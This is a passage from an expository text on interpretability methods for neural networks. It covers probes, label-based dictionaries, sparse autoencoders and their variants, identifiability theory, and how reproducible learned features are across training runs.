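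A probe can also memorise its labels. With 1,000 dimensions and only 500 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing it on new sentences helps, but the same words occur in many sentences, so a probe for nouns and verbs could succeed by recognising individual words. A control task measures how accurate a probe can become by memorising words. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the original probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs, a control score of 95% would suggest that memorising words could account for nearly all of that accuracy, while a control score of 60% would make the result more convincing.

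Probes can also be tested on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even from a network with random weights, so a probe that does equally well before and after the network is trained provides little evidence about what the network has learned. If the probe does better after training, the property has become easier to read, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it.

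### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov and colleagues combined labels with interventions in a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a task called indirect-object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary".

Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. They traced the task to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect which name is repeated, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

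This earlier work suggested three properties to label: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. For each value of each property, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of all the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gives a supervised dictionary with one vector per value, such as "the indirect object is Mary". To reconstruct an activation, they add the three vectors that match the prompt's labels to the overall average. Each vector always has the same strength, which suits names because a name is either in the sentence or not.

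They calculated the vectors from 20,000 prompts and tested them on 5,000 others. For much of the testing they used the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, which averages about 3.3 when nobody intervenes. The dictionary faced three causal tests:

1. **Sufficiency.** Replace the activations with their reconstructions. If the reconstructions contain what the task needs, the logit difference should stay about the same.
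2. **Necessity.** Remove the reconstructions, leaving the overall average and whatever the dictionary missed. The logit difference should fall about as far as it does when the average alone replaces the activations. If it fell from 3.3 to 0.3 with the average alone but only to 0.6 in this test, the score would be 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9.
3. **Sparse control.** Change one property by subtracting one vector and adding another, such as Mary's vector for Anna's. The model should then make the same prediction as it does when its activations come from a real prompt with that change.

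The dictionary did well on the first two tests. In the third, the edited model agreed with the real change in more than 80% of cases. Edits to the subject are less informative than the others because the model often made the expected prediction without an edit. Makelov and colleagues also split the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of vectors. Most contributions were close to zero, and the few large ones were those that Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

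This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because swapping a single vector changed the model's answer in the intended way. But the reconstructions come from the labels, so the result does not show that anyone can read the three properties from an activation. A good sufficiency score means the labels capture most of what the model needs from those activations for this task.

The results also depend on choosing the right properties, which Makelov and colleagues call a crucial decision. They had a detailed account of the task to guide them. They tried other sets of properties and found none better, but accept that very different sets might fit the model's computation equally well. One alternative set, which could in principle express more, approximated the same vectors in another form.

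### Features without labels

For most of what a language model does, nobody has an account like the one for indirect objects, so researchers do not know which properties to label. An unnamed feature can also distort the results for a named one. If nobody had thought of politeness, the French texts would still have given (1.48, 0.64), and researchers could not have detected the mixture from the language labels alone. They also could not have balanced the data for politeness, because they can only balance properties they have thought to record.

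Subtracting a reconstruction from an activation leaves a remainder that may contain unnamed features. In the indirect-object study, the necessity test showed that the remainder contributed little to choosing the right name. It could matter a great deal when GPT-2 small performs other tasks, such as continuing a recipe. A large remainder would show that the dictionary is incomplete, but not how many features are missing or what they represent.

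## Finding unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can search for features without naming them first if they assume that only a few are active on each input. They do this by applying sparse coding to a large collection of activations. Sparse coding comes from research on vision, and Arora and colleagues used it to separate the senses of words.

### Sparse coding of natural images

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

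I = Σ aᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a fixed pattern of light and dark, and aᵢ is its strength in this particular patch. The equation has the same form as the sum of feature directions that makes up an activation. Their algorithm had to find both the patterns and the strengths, which it did by minimising

(average squared error) + λ Σ log(1 + (aᵢ/σ)²),

where λ and σ are constants. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second makes it cheaper to use one strong pattern than several weak ones. With σ = 1, for example, a single strength of 1 costs log 2, or 0.69, while two strengths of 0.71 cost 0.81 together, although the squares add up to about 1 in both cases.

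Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images they had built from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. They then trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. Most of the 192 patterns it learned had a particular position, orientation and scale, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

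Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, gave very different patterns. It finds directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variance as possible. On natural images, its components spread across the whole patch. When Olshausen and Field destroyed the edges in the images by randomising the phases, the components looked the same, so they could not have come from the edges.

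A second problem, more important for superposition, is that the usual forms of principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most as many directions as the data have dimensions, as Shi and colleagues explain. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, and these need not be at right angles. But if a layer stores three features in two dimensions, either method misses at least one. When the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the features are independent and equally variable, the activations also have the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another.

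Sparse coding has no such limit, because the penalty on the strengths favors using only a few of the overlapping patterns for each image. The 1996 experiment used fewer patterns than pixels in a patch, but *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) focused on codes with more patterns than dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers at Anthropic first considered training networks that would not need decomposing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons were still polysemantic in networks forced to use very few of them at a time, in some cases only one. The paper explains why with a simple example. Suppose an input has one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network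 predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69.

They therefore decomposed the activations of an already trained network. Traditional sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every input. Bricken and colleagues tried several methods of this kind but settled on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that estimates all the strengths in one step and can process billions of activations. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover information that the network itself cannot access, though Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested this argument.

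Training a sparse autoencoder involves five steps:

1. The researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the activation h of one layer at every token.
2. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ). Each zᵢ is the value of one latent, with its own vector uᵢ and bias bᵢ.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Σ zᵢDᵢ + c. The vectors Dᵢ form the dictionary, and c is a constant vector.
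4. The loss for this activation is |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second, known as the L1 penalty, makes active latents costly.
5. Training adjusts uᵢ, bᵢ, Dᵢ and c to reduce the average loss.

The dictionary vectors usually have length one. Otherwise training could halve every latent and double the length of its vector, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

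A dictionary with three latents in two dimensions is enough to show the calculation. Let the encoder use the same vectors as the dictionary, let every bias be −0.2, and let c be zero. For the activation h = (2, 0.1), the latents are as follows:

| Latent | Dictionary vector | Product with h | After the bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
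| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.28 | −1.48 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.72 and the loss is 0.77. Latent values of 2, 0.1 and 0 would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty would make the loss 0.84. The loss is therefore lower for the less accurate reconstruction, which uses one latent instead of two. For an activation of (−1.2, −1.6), only the third latent would be active, again with a value of 1.8.

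In a trained autoencoder, uᵢ and Dᵢ can differ, for the same reason that the best vector for reading French differed from the vector that French adds to an activation. If a latent matches a feature, Dᵢ is the estimate of the feature's direction.

### Labelling and checking a latent

Training produces latents identified only by number. Researchers often name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even the texts that most activate a random direction can share a theme. Bricken and colleagues therefore made several further checks in their study of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of its 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096.

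One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated this latent. The proportion rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its value was above 5. It was inactive on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages, so a researcher looking at neurons one by one would probably have missed the feature.

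When the researchers then subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the network gave lower probabilities to Arabic tokens that actually came next. When they held the latent at its highest observed value, the network wrote text that matched the label. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations and had no information about the network's output, so these effects were independent evidence that the label was right.

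Nobody can examine thousands of latents this closely, so Bricken and colleagues partly automated the process. Anthropic's language model Claude read examples of tokens that activated a latent and wrote an explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would respond to new tokens. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest responses alone can be misleading. Claude's predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also judged which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely in the output, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

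One of the researchers also scored samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't suggest what the neuron represented, and 12 for latents. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Researchers can also label a latent by its effect on the output. Shu and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the latent's dictionary vector by each word's output vector and lists the words with the highest scores. For one latent, the list included "food", "Foods" and "consumer", and a text that activated it strongly was about cooking starch. Common words often have long vectors and can rank high on many lists, so a refined method gives less weight to words that score highly for many latents. Shu and colleagues cite recent studies in which output-based labels were more useful for controlling what a model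 writes.

An autoencoder can have well-labelled latents and still miss much of what the layer does. To measure how much is missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. The network's loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set all the neurons to zero, so the autoencoder recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They warn that recovering the last few per cent may require a great many rare features.

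At about the same time, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

### Faults in the original design

Later designs each try to correct a fault in the original autoencoder. The first fault is that the L1 penalty makes every active latent too small, even if they are the right ones. For a feature of strength t with no others active, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value, and this is smallest at z = t − λ/2. In the worked example, the latent had a value of 1.8 although the activation contained 2 units of its direction.

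The Gated autoencoder, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and penalises only the first calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, this removed the overall bias in the main settings tested. At many layers, the design needed only about half as many active latents as the older design for the same accuracy. Most of the improvement came from better dictionary directions, and only a small part from the corrected strengths. People who judged the latents without knowing their source found them about as interpretable as those of the older design.

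A second fault is that λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so researchers have to find a suitable value by trial and error. The TopK autoencoder of Gao and colleagues has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest values, setting the rest to zero. In the worked example with no biases and k = 1, it would keep the first latent at its full value of 2 and set the other two to zero.

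Large dictionaries also tend to accumulate dead latents, which are never active. Training can do little to improve a dead latent, because a latent contributes to the reconstruction only when it is active. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead started training with each encoder vector equal to its dictionary vector, and added a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in large dictionaries without such remedies, compared with 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents with them.

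TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens probably carry more information than others. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across the batch. Suppose k is 2 and the largest values are 5, 4 and 3 for one token and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for another. TopK keeps two values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. The disadvantage is that the other tokens in the batch now affect which latents are active for a given token.

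JumpReLU avoids this by learning a separate threshold for each latent during training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 2 stays at 2 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0. The penalty depends only on how many latents are active, so it does not shrink their values. Training relies on gradual changes in the loss, but this count changes in jumps, so JumpReLU has to use an approximation to the slope.

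All these autoencoders are still trained to minimise reconstruction error, which gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, even though the network may make little use of some of them. Braun and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders end to end. They replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalised changes in the network's next-token probabilities. One variant also penalised changes in the activations of later layers.

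Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the training objective made a large difference. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while the end-to-end variant that also reproduced later activations had two. When Braun and colleagues replaced the values along this direction with values from other inputs, at tokens after the first, the network's output barely changed. Most of the 593 latents therefore probably described variation that had little effect on the output.

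End-to-end training has its own weakness, because a reconstruction can produce the right output while changing the computations in the later layers. Shi and colleagues report that this happened when Braun and colleagues trained only on the output, and that the latents also varied between training runs.

None of these designs is clearly the best. Studies that compared Gated and TopK autoencoders used different dictionary sizes and measures of accuracy, and their results conflict. Nobody has tested whether the gains from gating and end-to-end training are additive. Another design, Matryoshka training, is meant to keep latents from splitting features or absorbing one another's.

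### Dictionaries for large models

The one-layer transformer was far simpler than commercial models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a publicly available Anthropic model. They used an L1 penalty to train three dictionaries on residual stream activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. For each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

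Some latents responded to abstract properties. One was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on other mistakes in code, such as division by zero. On correct code, setting this latent to three times its maximum made the model produce a false error message. On faulty code, setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

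Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including those that only call another function to do the addition. One test prompted the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With the addition latent set to five times its maximum, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum.

These interventions are good evidence that the dictionary vectors affect the output in the way their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about the latents' ordinary role, because they set the latents to values several times higher than any observed. There is some further evidence of the addition latent's ordinary role, since it was among the ten latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer when the model worked through code that used an addition function.

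Templeton and colleagues also checked that they hadn't merely rediscovered the model's neurons. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. For four latents with simple meanings, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the activating text matched each latent's label, and it judged all the strong activations highly consistent with the label. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a latent responds every time its supposed feature is present, because it is hard to collect a fair sample of texts about an abstract concept.

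Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google then released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders. It covers every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, at three sites per layer, and selected layers of a larger version. Researchers outside the large companies could then study such dictionaries without training their own.

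### Counting latents

It is tempting to conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features in its middle layer, but the researchers chose that number before training began. Many of the latents were also dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
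| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of live latents isn't a count of features either. It was still rising at the largest size, so these dictionaries give no sign of a natural total. The share of dead latents also grew, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce it, so the growth may not mean that the autoencoder was running out of features to find. The GPT-4 dictionary, with 7% dead latents, suggests that they were right, although it comes from a different model.

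Several live latents may describe the same feature, as perhaps most of the 593 in the end-to-end study did. The Gemma Scope release warns that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

The number of latents can also be lower than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger the dictionary generally has to be to include a latent for it, and they describe even their largest dictionary as incomplete. The number of latents could therefore be well above or well below the number of features, and we can't tell which from the autoencoder's loss.

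### Passages instead of tokens

Researchers have since used latents to steer models' behaviour and to remove selected knowledge from them. Both uses depend on which features the dictionary contains. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders trained on single tokens use too many latents to represent particular words and formatting. For example, a latent that seems to detect a model changing its plan may only detect the word "wait". It would then respond to "Please wait by the entrance" and miss a change of plan expressed in other words.

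Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training their autoencoders. One autoencoder reconstructed the average for the passage it received. Another predicted the average for a neighbouring passage of the same document, which rewarded it for representing the shared subject rather than the exact wording. They compared these with a BatchTopK autoencoder, using the language model Qwen3.5-9B and the same billion tokens of text. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time.

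To compare the dictionaries, the researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from each. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept and no simple rule about wording explained the pattern. In the autoencoder that reconstructed passages, 34.8% of latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% in the BatchTopK autoencoder. With cue words such as "wait" removed from the text, the autoencoder that reconstructed passages also detected 66% of the places where a model changed its plan, while those trained on tokens detected fewer than 5%. The autoencoder that predicted neighbouring passages was better at matching passages from the same document. It ranked the right partner in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best autoencoder trained on tokens.

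These are large gains for anyone who wants to detect topics or styles of reasoning. They come partly from changing the autoencoder's task, since an average over 500 tokens contains little trace of a feature that is active on only one of them. An autoencoder trained to predict the next passage is even less likely to represent such a feature. A researcher who wants to know how the model produced a particular word would still need a dictionary trained on single tokens.

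## When activations determine which features produced them

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly without containing any of the feature directions. In the earlier two-neuron example, French adds (0.6, 0.8) to an activation and politeness adds (−0.8, 0.6). The neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reproduce every activation in that layer exactly, as does any other pair of non-parallel vectors.

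The same freedom exists in layers of any size. Let the columns of a matrix W be the feature directions and let f list the strengths, so that h = Wf. Then, for any invertible matrix R,

h = Wf = (WR)(R⁻¹f),

so the directions in WR, with the strengths R⁻¹f, produce exactly the same activations. A low reconstruction error cannot rule them out. That takes a further assumption, usually about how the strengths vary. Identifiability is the condition that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of feature directions, apart from order, sign and scale. Order and scale always remain open, because a researcher can renumber the features, or double a direction and halve its strength, without changing any activation. The sign remains open too, unless strengths cannot be negative.

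### Two features, three clouds

Suppose we record the activations for thousands of texts and plot them as points on a plane. The shape they form depends on how the strengths of the French and politeness features vary across the texts.

If the two features are always active together with equal strength t, every activation is t × (−0.2, 1.4), and all the points lie on one line. Any two vectors that add up to (−0.2, 1.4) fit these points, such as (1, 0) and (−1.2, 1.4). A single feature with the direction (−0.2, 1.4) also fits them. No method can distinguish these descriptions, because they all predict the same activations. Labels would not help either, since the French texts and the polite texts are the same texts.

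This is the formal counterpart of James's imaginary world in which all cold things are wet. The parallel is in the data, where two qualities never vary separately. It doesn't imply that people and sparse autoencoders use the same mechanism to distinguish qualities that do vary separately.

Features that always occur together can still be separated if their strengths vary. If both strengths range independently from 0 to 1, the points fill a square whose sides run along the two feature directions. A method that assumes independent strengths can find those sides. Assuming sparsity doesn't help, because nearly every point needs two active features whichever pair of axes we choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore applies its warning about features that always co-occur only to methods that make no additional assumptions.

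Suppose the strengths are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance σ². The probability density of a pair of strengths is then proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2σ²). Because the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, f₁² + f₂² equals |h|², so the density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The cloud of points is therefore round, and every pair of perpendicular axes fits it equally well. Unequal variances would turn it into an ellipse, but the ellipse's axes are the feature directions only if those directions are perpendicular. Without that assumption, the ambiguity remains, because the ellipse can be stretched back into a circle.

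Sparse features leave a much clearer pattern. If each feature is active on 10% of texts, independently of the other, then 81% of texts have neither feature, 18% have exactly one and 1% have both. About 95% of the nonzero activations therefore lie on one of two arms, which point along the features' true directions. Sparse coding can find these arms because it penalizes the sum of the features' absolute strengths. For a point at distance t along an arm, that sum is t with the true axes and rises to t(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) if the axes are rotated by an angle θ, which is 1.41t at 45 degrees. The arms need not be perpendicular, and a plane can contain three or more of them, so the same idea applies to superposition. Each feature must sometimes occur without the other, as in James's law of varying concomitants.

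### What makes a set of directions unique

Independent component analysis assumes that features have independent strengths and that at most one feature's strengths are Gaussian. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that activations then determine the features' directions, apart from order, sign and scale, if there are no more features than dimensions. If two features had Gaussian strengths, we could rotate their directions into each other without changing the distribution of activations, as in the round cloud.

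Non-Gaussianity helps because mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Suppose two independent features each equal +1 on 5% of inputs, −1 on another 5%, and zero otherwise. The kurtosis is 10 along either feature's direction but 6.5 along an axis at 45 degrees to both, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3. An algorithm can therefore search for the axes along which activations are least Gaussian. Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showed in 2004 that the directions are identifiable even when features outnumber dimensions, provided none of the feature strengths is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, though the usual algorithms do not find the extra directions.

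These results also require the features to add linearly. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independence is not enough if the map from features to data can be any smooth function. The idea of the proof takes three steps:

1. Stretch each of two independent strengths separately until it is Gaussian.
2. Rotate the resulting round cloud.
3. Reverse the stretching.

This gives two new quantities that are independent and have the same distributions as the original strengths, but each depends on both originals. A sufficiently flexible decoder could produce the same data from either pair. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Their theorem is consistent with Comon's because the activations are no longer a linear combination of the warped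 quantities. But it means that a researcher who cannot rely on the linear representation hypothesis for some feature needs another assumption.

Independence is unrealistic for many features of text, since a passage about Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. Theorems about sparse dictionaries can do without it. Peng and colleagues proved one for layers with more features than dimensions, under these conditions:

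- Every activation is an exact sum of at most K active features, and no strength is negative.
- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so two different combinations of K features never give the same activation.
- The inputs include every set of K features, with strengths that vary freely enough. They would not if, for instance, two of the features always had equal strength.

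No other dictionary that meets the second condition can then reproduce all the activations with the same number of directions and the same limit on active features. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person must combine that word with another meaning "no pavement". The vocabulary is then as large as one containing "tree" and "pavement", but the description takes two words instead of one.

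No real dataset could meet the third condition, because a layer with 100,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, has about 10¹⁸⁵ possible sets of active features. A second theorem by Peng and colleagues, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small for all the features and reproduce the activations only approximately. It requires instead that whenever one feature is active, each other feature is inactive with at least some fixed probability ρ. This is James's idea of varying concomitants as a condition on data, which must include, for example, impolite French texts and polite texts in other languages.

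If the strengths of the active features also vary over their whole range, a dictionary with the right sparsity and nearly the lowest possible error will contain good approximations of the common features. A feature counts as common if its frequency is high enough relative to the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee for a dictionary of m latents covers a number of features proportional to √m. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than that.

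Peng and colleagues tested two predictions of the theory on models that turn whole texts into vectors. In autoencoders with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the median for principal component analysis was 1%. The theory predicts this kind of agreement, but a direction that represents a mixture of features could also recur across autoencoders if the mixture is common in all the training texts.

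### What sparse autoencoders can recover

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an autoencoder may fail to recover the features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple autoencoder that uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They proved that the true directions minimise its reconstruction error when the features are arranged like those in the toy models of superposition.

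Latents can reconstruct an activation exactly and still have the wrong values. In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. They sum to the activation (0.5, 0.2), which latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 reconstruct exactly. The second feature is the strongest, but its latent is smaller than the first feature's, and the third feature's latent is zero.

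Cui and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. As the probability that a feature is inactive approaches 1, almost every nonzero activation contains just one feature. They prove that in this limit the true directions are the only solution, provided there are as many latents as features and no two directions have a positive overlap. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used many latents per token, so language models are far from this limit.

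Full recovery in their sense requires the strengths as well as the directions. In the example, the directions were right and only the strengths could not be recovered, because no decoder can work out the strengths of two opposite features from their difference alone. The result is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which allows any method of computing the strengths and excludes directions that cancel.

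Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and show that an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features. A small example shows how this can happen. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are never active together. One latent computes 2h₁ + h₂ and has the dictionary vector (2/3, −1/3), and the other computes h₁ + 2h₂ and has the vector (−1/3, 2/3). For the activation (1, 0), the latents are 2 and 1, and the reconstruction is

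2 × (2/3, −1/3) + 1 × (−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0).

The activation (0, 1) works the same way. Each latent responds to both features, and neither dictionary vector matches a feature direction. An L1 penalty would penalize this solution more than the true one, because with dictionary vectors of length one, its latents add up to 2.24, compared with 1 for the true directions. The non-identifiability theorem of Tang and colleagues covers only reconstruction error, so a sparsity penalty may rule out many of the false solutions.

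Training can also stop short of the best solution. Tang and colleagues describe an autoencoder with two latents, one of them dead, that keeps only the largest latent for each input. The live latent has a value of 1 for both features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its dictionary vector is (0.5, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.5 for each feature. Changing only the vector or only the latent's values would not reduce the error, so training that adjusts one at a time is stuck, although using both latents would reduce the error to zero. Resetting dead latents can help training escape, and in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, it lowered the final loss.

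Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls the encoder and dictionary vectors of a few latents towards directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on artificial activations with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each inactive on 99% of inputs. They counted a feature as recovered if some encoder vector had a cosine above 0.95 with its direction, and scored only the features they had not anchored. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK autoencoders and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK.

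ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered no features by this standard, with or without anchoring. This may be partly because the test used encoder vectors, which don't have to match the feature directions.

For a test on real data, the researchers used vectors that CLIP, an image model, produces for photographs. Because the true features are unknown, they used the average vector of each class of photograph as a stand-in and anchored 30 latents. The proportion of class averages that the TopK autoencoder recovered rose from 0% to 24.1%. This is weaker evidence because they did not subtract the overall average from the class averages, so those averages all include whatever the photographs have in common. Anchoring also needs labels or known directions, so it can only partly replace the search for unnamed features.

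In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) model each activation as a sparse sum of features with nonnegative strengths, and allow more features than dimensions. They prove that their training algorithm, bias adaptation, recovers all the features when the data come from this model and meet further conditions. The algorithm adjusts the bias of each latent during training to control how often it is active. For language models, they developed a variant that divides the latents into groups with different target activation frequencies. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this variant learned more consistent features across training runs than the methods they compared it with. This consistency is encouraging, but it does not prove that the variant recovered the underlying features, and nobody knows whether real activations meet the conditions of the theorem.

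### Changing only the random seed

Researchers do not know the true features of a language model, but they can check whether repeated training gives the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize the similarity within pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by dictionary vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

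Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even shared latents need not have identical directions, because a match with a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. But matches this close are very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's best match among 32,768 others would have a cosine of about 0.15.

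Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A good explanation therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same latent.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of features. They also found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, though not necessarily a smaller number. If features greatly outnumber latents, two runs may both learn the common features but use their remaining latents for different rare ones, as the recovery principle would allow.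 In their experiments, the latents that were active most often tended to be the ones found in every run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared their dictionary vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and layers differ, and this test doesn't require encoder vectors to match.

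They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
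| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU autoencoders were the most stable and the least accurate at reconstruction, and they were among those that recovered no features in the artificial test by Tang and colleagues. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are correct. For example, if French and politeness always occurred together with equal strength, every training run might find the same mixed direction, (−0.2, 1.4).

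Stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones on average, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compare their effects fairly. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents often referred to fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often referred to phrases and grammatical roles.

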